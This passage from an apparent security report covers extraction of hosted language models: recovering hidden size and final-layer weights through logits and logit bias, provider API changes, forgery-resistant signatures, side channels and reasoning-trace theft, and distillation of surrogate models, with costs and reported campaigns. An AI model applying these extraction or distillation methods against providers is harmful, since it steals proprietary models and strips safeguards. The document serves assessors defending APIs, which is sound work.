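| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| cat | (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| dog | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
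| ran | (2, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| sat | (1, −1) | −1 | 3 | 1 |

The attacker sees the logits but not W or the hidden states, and can still work out that column C is 0.8 times column A plus 0.6 times column B. For "ran", 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, and the same mixture works in every other row. Five unrelated numbers would almost never fit a mixture of A and B. Any further prompt would also give some mixture of A and B, so all the model's possible outputs lie on a two-dimensional plane inside a five-dimensional space. The plane's dimension, two, is the hidden size.

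For a real model, the attacker stacks thousands of these lists into one matrix and runs a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and gives each a size, called its singular value. The three columns above have singular values of 8.94, 3.87 and 0. Two of these are nonzero, so the hidden size is two. Rounding turns the zeros into very small numbers, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the singular values. The drop appears only if the number of prompts exceeds the hidden size.

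The same data almost gives W itself. Columns A and B, side by side, form a matrix equal to W·G, where G is a two-by-two matrix with the hidden states (1, 2) and (2, −1) as its columns. The attacker has W·G but doesn't know G, so the recovered row for "cat" is (2, −1) instead of (0, 1). These outputs can't settle which is right, because

W·h = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·h)

and a model whose last layer was W·G, with earlier layers adjusted to produce G⁻¹·h, would return exactly the same logits. Some relations between tokens survive. In both versions, the row for "dog" is the sum of the rows for "the" and "cat".

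### What two groups recovered in 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number that the software adds to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. Developers use it to ban or encourage particular words.

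The combination gave away the rest of the scores. Suppose a large bias B lifts an unlikely token i into the top five, next to a token R that was already there. The API reports log-probabilities y_i and y_R, and the original logits z satisfy

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

The softmax subtracts the same amount from both tokens' logits, so that amount cancels in the difference between them. Each query could cover four new tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 took about 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the hidden size took far fewer queries, since the attacker could ignore most of the vocabulary.

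| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also compared the recovered layer with the real one. After they fitted the unknown transformation G, the typical error was less than 0.0007 per weight. The method did about as well or better on open-weight models, where a random matrix would have been off by about 0.02. It gave a clearly wrong answer for only one of the six open-weight models they tested, GPT-2 Small, where it found 757 dimensions instead of 768 because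 the model uses only 757 of them.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Even so, they made the plausible but unconfirmed guess that the true hidden size was 4,096, because designers tend to choose powers of two and corrupted responses can only add dimensions. About 500 corrupted responses would explain the gap.

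### How much of the model that is

With a vocabulary of 100,256 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, the last layer has about 411 million entries. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with this hidden size have around 7 billion parameters, but warned that gpt-3.5-turbo might have many more if it used only some of them for each token. The last layer would be about 6% of a model with 7 billion parameters and about 0.2% of one with 175 billion, though a model as large as the second would probably have a larger hidden size. The unknown matrix G would have about 17 million entries, or 4% as many as the last layer.

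A thief can't do much with this layer, because it only converts hidden states into scores, and the thief still lacks the layers that produce the hidden states. The attack can't simply continue to earlier layers, because it depends on the last step being linear, and the steps before it aren't. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer.

The hidden size alone may interest a competitor more, since it helps them estimate how large the model is and therefore what it costs to run. But a provider could fake that number too. Carlini's group made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding extra columns to its last layer and feeding them random noise, scaled so that it barely affected the predictions.

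### How the providers changed their APIs

The attackers notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI changed its API on March 3, 2024. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias and wasn't vulnerable to this attack.

In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer reported that after OpenAI's change, a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. Customers could therefore no longer lift an unlikely token into the reported top five and read its log-probability. In 2023, OpenAI had already withdrawn a related combination of API options that returned log-probabilities for the tokens in the customer's own prompt, which would have made the attack even cheaper.

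These changes made the attack require more queries, but did not make it impossible. As long as a customer can set a bias and see which token wins, they can learn something about the scores. The best attack of this kind that Carlini and colleagues found needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the 0.25 needed when log-probabilities were available.

One suggested defense is to replace the logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve its most common use. But Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that a customer who keeps banning whichever token comes first will eventually learn the order of the whole vocabulary. Tokens with similar rows in W tend to move up and down that order together, so a large collection of rankings roughly reveals the space that W spans, even if the API returns no probabilities.

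That finding disproves the assumption that hiding probabilities is enough to protect the last layer, though the practical danger looks small. The experiments used open-weight models, mostly one with 70 million parameters, and one of the recoveries used 65,536 complete rankings. Collecting those through a ban list, one token at a time, would take about 3.3 billion queries. Limiting the number of ranked tokens is also an effective defence. When the limit equalled the hidden size, the recovered layer resembled the target's less than a similar public model's last layer did.

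### What the interfaces return in 2026

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer later reported that they had worked for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until that day, when the API began rejecting requests for them. J_Kvt, who had asked Google about the withdrawal, could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

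OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked log-probabilities since the first one, o1-preview, according to a developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. GPT-5.1 is an exception, and developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* also got them from several later models, up to GPT-5.4. One developer's request for 20 alternatives per token succeeded on GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, but the same request to its mini version failed with a server error. OpenAI lets developers turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If any of these models provide log-probabilities, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are more likely to.

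Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log-probabilities and logit bias among the settings that its compatibility layer for Claude ignores. A developer who switches from OpenAI's API can leave both settings in the request, but they will have no effect.

On this evidence, the cheap attack of 2024 no longer works against these three companies' current models. The attack requires scores for the same few thousand tokens on every prompt, and most of those tokens never reach the top twenty. Twenty log-probabilities per token can still help someone distill the model.

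An assessor should test each model and endpoint instead of relying on a general description of the provider, since such descriptions go out of date quickly. For example, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, October 2025) described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider of log-probabilities, three months after Google had introduced them. The assessor should also test older models, because a provider may leave a feature on them that it has removed from newer ones.

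### Recognising a model by its scores

The same geometry that gives away the hidden size also lets a customer check what a provider is serving. In the five-token model, every list of logits obeys three equations:

- dog = the + cat
- ran = the + dog
- sat = the − cat

Suppose an auditor has worked out these equations and sends prompt A again a month later. If the answer is still (1, 2, 3, 4, −1), there is no sign of a change. If it is (2, −1, 1, 3, 3), the scores have changed but the equations still hold, so the provider has probably kept the last layer and either changed a hidden prompt or retrained other layers. If it is (1, 2, 3, 4, 0), the third equation fails, so the last layer has changed. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues proposed this kind of test for catching unannounced updates. They showed on small open-weight models that a single list of scores was enough to distinguish one saved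 version of a model from the versions saved just before and after it.

The test could also expose a company that sells someone else's open-weight model as its own. A match would be strong evidence, but a mismatch would prove little, because even slight fine-tuning changes the equations.

Anyone who has worked out the equations can also invent scores that satisfy them, which is a problem if the scores are meant to prove where an output came from. Finlayson and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a second constraint. Nearly all modern language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. The three hidden states in the example all have length √5, so the logits also satisfy

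the² + cat² = 5

A forger might offer (1, 1, 2, 3, 0). It satisfies all three earlier equations, but 1² + 1² is 2, so it didn't come from this model. In a real model, the corresponding surface is an ellipse in thousands of dimensions. In tests with popular open-weight models, the model that produced a list of scores always matched it most closely, by several orders of magnitude.

A forger would first have to find the ellipse, and the number of samples needed grows with the square of the hidden size. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Fitting the ellipse to the samples is harder still, and a rough extrapolation from small cases suggests it would take thousands of years for a 70-billion-parameter model. The 2025 work calls the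 signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable because nobody has ruled out a shortcut. One proposed use is in lawsuits. If a provider had deposited its ellipse with a trusted third party and later denied that its model produced a harmful output, the third party could check the scores attached to that output against the ellipse.

Token rankings provide a stronger signature, because a given last layer cannot produce most orderings of the vocabulary. In 2026, Finlayson and colleagues proved that constructing another last layer that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard in general. The signature is also fragile. After a single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the updated model could no longer produce any of 100 complete rankings taken from the original. If somebody posts a file said to contain a company's leaked weights, a few long rankings from the company's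 API would therefore show whether the file is genuine. Rankings can't be used to recognise a model distilled or retrained from the original, because the signature doesn't survive further training.

Twenty alternatives are too few for any of this. The 2026 study needed the top 2,481 tokens of a ranking to tell the open-weight model Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version. Auditors would therefore need a provider to give them more alternatives than it gives ordinary customers.

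### Side channels and hidden reasoning

A side channel is information that leaks from the way a computer runs a model instead of from the answer itself. What an attacker can learn depends on how close they can get to the hardware:

- **An ordinary customer** can time the responses. Slow output may indicate a large model, but it may also mean slow chips or a busy server.
- **Someone running programs on the same server** can learn more. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2020 by Wei and others, in which an attacker in this position recovered the sizes of all the hidden layers.
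- **Someone who can measure the chip's power consumption** may be able to recover weights, mainly on devices that customers own.

An API can also leak hidden reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that outsiders could recover reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had concealed. The researchers disclosed the flaw to the providers.

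### A checklist for an API

An assessor can go through this list for every model and endpoint that a customer can reach, including old ones.

| Feature | What it can reveal | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Behaviour, which is enough to train a surrogate | How much text one customer can collect |
| Log-probabilities of the top few tokens | Soft targets for distillation | How many alternatives each model returns |
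| Scores for the whole vocabulary | The hidden size, and the last layer up to an unknown transformation | Whether any endpoint returns them |
| Logit bias together with log-probabilities | The same, if the bias changes the reported scores | Whether the reported scores differ with and without a bias |
| Logit bias alone | The same, with about 15 times as many queries | Limits on the number of biased requests |
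| Log-probabilities for the prompt's own tokens | Scores at many positions in one query | Whether customers can combine them with other settings |
| A list of banned tokens | The order of the tokens and, from very many rankings, a rough last layer | The maximum length of the list |
| Temperature and other sampling controls | Possibly the scores, through repeated queries | The range of values the API accepts |
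| Reasoning summaries | Examples of how the model breaks down a problem | Whether they are on by default |
| Response times | Rough hints about size and hardware | Whether timings differ clearly between models |
| Servers shared with other customers | The sizes of the hidden layers | Who else can run programs on the machine |

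## Estimating how much capability a copy gains from answers

An attacker who can't recover the weights can still collect a hosted model's answers and train another model, a surrogate, to produce similar ones. No provider can rule this out, because it sells the answers. The surrogate's capability is harder to predict. In published experiments, some surrogates became nearly as capable as their targets and others barely improved. Most of the difference depends on where the attacker gets the inputs, how many answers they collect, how capable the surrogate is before this training, and whether the answers include reasoning.

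### The procedure and a way to score it

The attack has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, x₁ to x_N.
2. Send each one to the target M and store the answer, M(xᵢ).
3. Train a surrogate M′ on the pairs.
4. Test the surrogate on tasks that aren't among the pairs.

Zhao and colleagues write step 3 as a search for the surrogate with the smallest total loss:

M′ = argmin Σᵢ L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ))

The loss L measures how far the surrogate's output is from the target's. For a language model, it is usually −ln p for each token, where p is the probability the surrogate assigned to the token the target generated. If the target generated "Paris" and the surrogate assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If training raises that probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22.

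A low loss only means that the surrogate can reproduce the answers in the training set, which is why step 4 needs fresh tasks. Even then, the raw score can mislead, because a surrogate that began as a strong open-weight model would have scored well without the target's help. A more useful figure is the share of the gap that training closed:

gap closed = (S − S₀) / (T − S₀)

Here T is the target's score, and S₀ and S are the surrogate's scores before and after training. A surrogate that goes from 40% to 55% on a test where the target gets 70% has closed half the gap. For a classifier that starts with no knowledge of the classes, S₀ is the score from guessing.

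### Early experiments on classifiers

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tested how much an attacker needs to know about the target's training images. Their four targets classified everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and stages of diabetic eye disease. They collected each target's answers to 60,000 pictures drawn at random, without regard to the target's categories, from one of two large public collections. Each collection included more than 40% of the everyday-object categories, but at most 1% of the 200 bird species and none of the stages of eye disease.

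The surrogates still reached 81% to 96% of their targets' accuracy. On birds, for example, a surrogate classified 68.0% of images correctly and the target 76.5%. The pictures used for training didn't need to show the right birds, for the same reason that the student trained by Hinton and colleagues could learn about 3s from images of other digits. Orekondy and colleagues estimated that an attacker could make a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis API for as little as $30.

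The 81% figure comes from the eye-disease model, where the surrogate scored 47.0% and the target 58.1%. It slightly overstates how much the surrogate gained, because the test had five equally common stages and guessing would score 20%. The surrogate closed 71% of the gap between guessing and the target's score.

All these surrogates began as networks that already recognised a thousand kinds of object. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that Atli and others later repeated the attack and found that it worked well if both the target and the surrogate had started from pretrained networks.

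Language classifiers were at least as easy to copy. In 2018 Google released BERT, a pretrained language model that developers could adapt to their own tasks with fairly little data. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) attacked four such adaptations in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. Some of their queries used text from Wikipedia, and others were random strings of words, such as "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?"

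| Task | Queries | Cost | Target | Surrogate, random words | Surrogate, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |
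| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Not tested | 72.7% |

The third row uses F1, a score out of 100 for the overlap between the words given and the correct words. In the yes-or-no task, always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%, so the $5 surrogate closed only about a third of the gap between that score and the original model's. With 50 times as many queries, it closed about three quarters. More queries didn't always help. On film reviews, a tenth of the budget gave 89.6%, the full budget gave 91.4%, and ten times the full budget also gave 91.4%.

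Nonsense queries can train a surrogate because it has already learned English in pretraining. When Krishna and colleagues used a small network without pretraining as the surrogate, it scored 79.5 on the passage task after training on BERT's answers to real questions, but 55.9 after training on answers to random words. XLNet, a newer pretrained model, scored 89.2 when trained on answers to the Wikipedia queries, three points more than BERT did as a surrogate. An attacker who starts with a better model can therefore use lower-quality queries.

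In a third study, *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of the inputs directly. They attacked a classifier that was 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. The surrogate reached 93.5% when they queried the classifier with similar photographs from a related collection, at most 66.6% with pictures of house numbers, and 37.2% with handwritten digits.

They then used no collected images. Instead, a second network, the generator, produced images designed to make the surrogate and the target disagree. The two networks trained in turns, the surrogate to match the target on those images and the generator to produce new disagreements. To find out which changes to an image would increase the disagreement, the attacker had to alter it slightly and query the target again, so the attack took millions of queries. Copying a house-number classifier took 2 million queries,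 and the surrogate reached 99% of the target's accuracy. Copying the CIFAR-10 classifier took 20 million queries, and the surrogate reached 92% of the target's accuracy. At about 93 cents per thousand queries, the rate behind the film-review figure, 20 million queries would cost roughly $18,500.

Later methods do better. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) reports more than twice the accuracy of the 2020 method with significantly fewer queries, and *CaBaGe* (2024) reports a surrogate with 75.96% accuracy, compared with the target's 77.52%. An assessor shouldn't assume that a classifier is safe because its training data is rare or private, especially if it returns probabilities.

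### The dispute over imitating ChatGPT

A chat model has much more to copy than a classifier with a fixed list of answers. But by 2023, developers were training small open-weight models on ChatGPT's responses and reporting that the copies nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) doubted this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained imitation models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text. Most of that text came from conversations people had already posted online, including about 50,000 from ShareGPT, a website for sharing chats with ChatGPT. An attacker who uses posted conversations sends the provider no queries for that part of the data, so the provider has nothing to detect.

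In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitations did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger model helped, but adding more imitation data didn't.

One pair of responses shows how the raters could miss this. When asked how one family of learning algorithms improves on another, ChatGPT and the imitation both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's content was mostly correct, but the imitation's was entirely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject could judge only the style, which the imitation had copied well.

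Gudibande and colleagues also tried to copy a single skill, answering questions about facts in Wikipedia. They gave ChatGPT ten sample questions with answers and had it write 6,000 similar pairs. A model trained on those pairs improved a great deal on such questions and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. They concluded that copying one skill was feasible, but that copying all of ChatGPT's abilities would take either an unwieldy amount of data or a much better starting model.

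### What changed with reasoning traces

By 2025, much better starting models were available, and so were target models that wrote out their reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace and an answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15. Gemini scored 60.0%.

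The model solved two more problems when the software made it think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. Those two shouldn't count as copied ability. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that scores can increase with the permitted amount of thinking whether or not a model was trained by distillation.

The figure of 1,000 examples also understates the number of queries. Muennighoff and colleagues collected Gemini's responses to 59,029 questions and then chose 1,000. They favoured varied questions that had produced long traces and that neither Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct nor a smaller Qwen model had solved. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave much worse results, and training on all 59,029 was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000. An attacker who knows in advance which questions to ask would therefore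 need few enough responses to pass for an ordinary customer.

DeepSeek worked on a larger scale with its own reasoning model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained six smaller open-weight models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without a teacher, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the distilled model of the same size did better. However, DeepSeek owned R1 and had its full reasoning traces, which an outsider attacking most hosted models would not have.

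Muennighoff and colleagues list AIME scores for several students with 32 billion parameters. The last column takes Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's 26.7% as the starting score.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Student's score | Teacher's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, without extra thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 70% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% | 71% |
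| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% | 69% |
| R1-distill | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% | 86% |

Comparisons between these percentages are rough, since one problem is worth 3.3 points and R1-distill started from a slightly different version of Qwen. Still, the quality of the teacher seems to have mattered more than the number of examples. Bespoke-32B, which had a better teacher than Sky-T1, scored 20 points higher after training on the same number of examples. With R1 as the teacher, increasing the number of examples from 17,000 to 800,000 added only about 9 points, or three problems.

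### Why both findings can be right

The 2023 and 2025 experiments differ in almost everything that affects the outcome. Gudibande and colleagues started with models that had at most 13 billion parameters and were weak by later standards. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the 2025 starting model, could already solve 84% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition questions, before it was trained on Gemini's output. Gudibande and colleagues had allowed for an exception when the starting model is more capable, and the 2025 result is an example of it.

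The tests also measured different things. A model can't answer a factual question if the fact is missing from both its original training and the new examples, and even 100,000 chats cover only a tiny part of the facts ChatGPT can supply. A habit such as checking an intermediate result applies to thousands of problems, so a few examples may be enough to teach it. The s1 data fits this explanation. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct, so the student must have learned something other than the right answers, most likely how to work through a problem.

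The third difference is the reasoning itself. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training with and without it, using Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. With reasoning traces from small or mid-sized commercial models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, it scored between 51.8% and 54.8%. Summaries of the traces helped less than full traces but generally more than answers alone.

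That jump probably overstates how much ability the student acquired. The untrained model scored below 1% on school arithmetic, probably because it rarely set out its working or gave an answer in the expected form, and almost any worked examples could have fixed that. The same traces helped much less on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The student scored 11.3% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 12.1% and 16.3% after training on traces from the three commercial teachers. With 3 billion parameters, it was apparently too small to learn much from the teachers' reasoning.

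No published experiment has varied the starting model, the type of skill and the presence of reasoning one at a time on the same target, so how much each contributes is unknown. Their combined effect matters more to an assessor. A capable student model can gain a great deal from a few thousand responses if it copies reasoning in one field. A weak student trained on answers without reasoning, across all subjects, will mostly pick up the style.

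### Where a student stops benefiting

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) cites studies in which a strong teacher's reasoning exceeded what the student could learn, and others in which the gains were uneven. Some developers therefore order the examples from easy to hard or adjust them to the student's level.

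*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) measured the mismatch for web agents, which are models that carry out tasks by clicking and typing on websites. It used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives each token a probability of one twentieth, the perplexity is 20. The teacher's corrections had several times the perplexity of the student's own steps. The difference was up to tenfold for the reasoning, but the corrected actions were much closer to what the student would have done. If the student is trained on the whole text, much of the training therefore teaches it to write like the teacher. The study addresses this by giving more weight to the parts of the reasoning that make the correct action more likely.

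On long tasks, a student that only imitates a teacher's successful attempts gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lets the student consult a black-box teacher during a task, and uses the consultation to score the student's own attempts. The student scored 59.8 on the study's main test, compared with 55.4 when it imitated the responses it got from the teacher and 47.5 when it could consult the teacher but skipped the distillation step.

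The improvement carried over to other tests that the student took without an adviser. On coding and computer tasks, a student with 9 billion parameters scored 30.3, and a model of the same generation with 35 billion scored 30.6. But the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the total parameter counts overstate its advantage.

For a provider, these methods mean that results from simple imitation set a lower limit on what an attacker can gain. The full method scored 4.4 points higher than imitation by using the teacher differently, even though the teacher returned only text and no logits.

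### What the answers cost

At OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each cost $100,000. That is less than 2% of what DeepSeek says it spent on the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek put that run at about $5.6 million in rented chips, not counting earlier research and failed experiments.

But training from scratch produces a complete model, whereas the million answers are only useful to someone who already has a good one. That model may be free to download, as Qwen's was for s1, but only because another company paid to train it. It is fairer to compare the price of the answers with the cost of improving the same starting model in other ways, such as hiring experts to write solutions or running reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) puts illicit distillation at "a fraction"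 of the time, computing power and cost of independent development, but gives no figures.

The $100,000 also leaves out several costs. In the table, the ratio of discarded answers comes from s1 and the other quantities are invented.

| Cost left out | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 tokens each, at $10 per million | Adds $5,000 |
| Hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output | 8,000 tokens behind each answer | Adds $400,000 |
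| Resending earlier text in long tasks | 20,000 tasks of 50 turns, each turn including everything the model wrote before | Adds $490,000 before any discount for repeated input |
| Discarded answers | Keeping 1 in 59 | Makes each usable example 59 times as expensive |
| Training the student | 32 billion parameters, three passes over the answers, $2 per chip-hour | Adds about $1,600 |

The last figure assumes the usual six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and chips running at about 40% of their top speed. Even if the true figure is several times higher, training costs little compared with the API bill. An attacker also has to pay for engineers, prompts and failed runs, and may need disguised accounts if they are breaking the provider's terms.

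An attacker can lower the cost by using a cheaper teacher model, collecting conversations that other people have posted, or using stolen credentials. A million long answers would probably cost between tens of thousands of dollars and about a million dollars, a price that won't by itself deter a competitor that already trains models.

### Dangerous abilities and missing safeguards

A competitor usually wants skills such as programming, but the student may gain others too. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model "can help achieve dangerous capabilities" in areas such as biology and hacking, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. It attributed this to general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task.

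Anthropic reported that distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than outsiders had collected in the campaigns it described. Those campaigns ranged from about 400,000 to 151 million exchanges, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how many exchanges the improvement took. Anthropic didn't identify the student model or the training data, and it gave no benchmark or score, so readers can't tell whether the effect was large or small.

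The claim is plausible, though more so for hacking than for biology. Hacking relies heavily on programming and on persistence in long tasks, and attackers collect examples of both. In biology, better reasoning could help a student use facts it already has, but the 2023 experiments suggest it wouldn't supply missing ones. After training on mostly mathematical material, s1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. This supports the claim only weakly, because the material also included some physics and biology.

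A convincing test would give the same dangerous-capability questions to three versions of one student model: the original, one distilled from the hosted model, and one trained on the same number of answers from an open-weight model. If the copy distilled from the hosted model did much better than the original but no better than the copy trained on open-weight answers, the danger would come from distillation in general, and protecting the hosted model would achieve little.

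Anthropic also stated that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to a distilled model. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* had used the milder phrase "unlikely to retain", and the company published no measurements to explain the change. No measurement is needed for safeguards that aren't part of the answers, such as a filter on the provider's servers or a check on who may open an account, because a student can't learn them from the answers. A student could learn to imitate refusals, which are part of the target's behaviour, but it would need to see them first, and an attacker who asks a million programming questions will collect very few.

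DeepSeek's models provide a public example. R1's training included a safety stage that used 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that no such stage is documented for the two distilled students it examined, which learned only from R1's outputs. That doesn't establish how often they refuse, because a student can also inherit refusals from its starting model. The largest of DeepSeek's students began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to decline harmful requests. To find out what distillation did to a student's safeguards, an assessor has to compare the student's refusals with those of both its starting model and its teacher.

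## Weighing reports of large distillation campaigns

Since January 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government have reported attempts to copy American models through their interfaces. Most of the companies they have named are Chinese. These accusations usually combine four claims: that the traffic occurred, that a named company sent it, that the company trained a named model on the answers, and that this improved the model. A provider can confirm the traffic from its logs and may be able to identify the sender. The logs seldom show what the sender did with the answers, and the accusers have published much less about that.

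### What each accuser reported

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and its app soon became the most popular free iPhone app. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI then said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI investigated.

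OpenAI made a fuller accusation in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on February 12, 2026. Deccan Chronicle carried Bloomberg's report on the letter, *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically. Bloomberg's report does not include the number of accounts or requests.

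On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google named no company, and attributed extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world. It said its systems had detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces, so the attackers may have gained little.

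Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it also accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, in a letter seen by Reuters and summarised in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In September, Anthropic gave new figures for five companies, which add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total.

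In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, issued a memorandum about "industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China. In July he accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China.

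| Source | Accused | Period | Volume | Target | Published basis of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's letter, via Deccan Chronicle | DeepSeek | After R1's release | No figure | OpenAI's models | Accounts linked to employees |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Nobody named | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Gemini's reasoning | None |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers | Metadata traced to specific researchers |
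| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, vision | Metadata matched to senior staff |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, public product roadmap |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | "High confidence", method not given |
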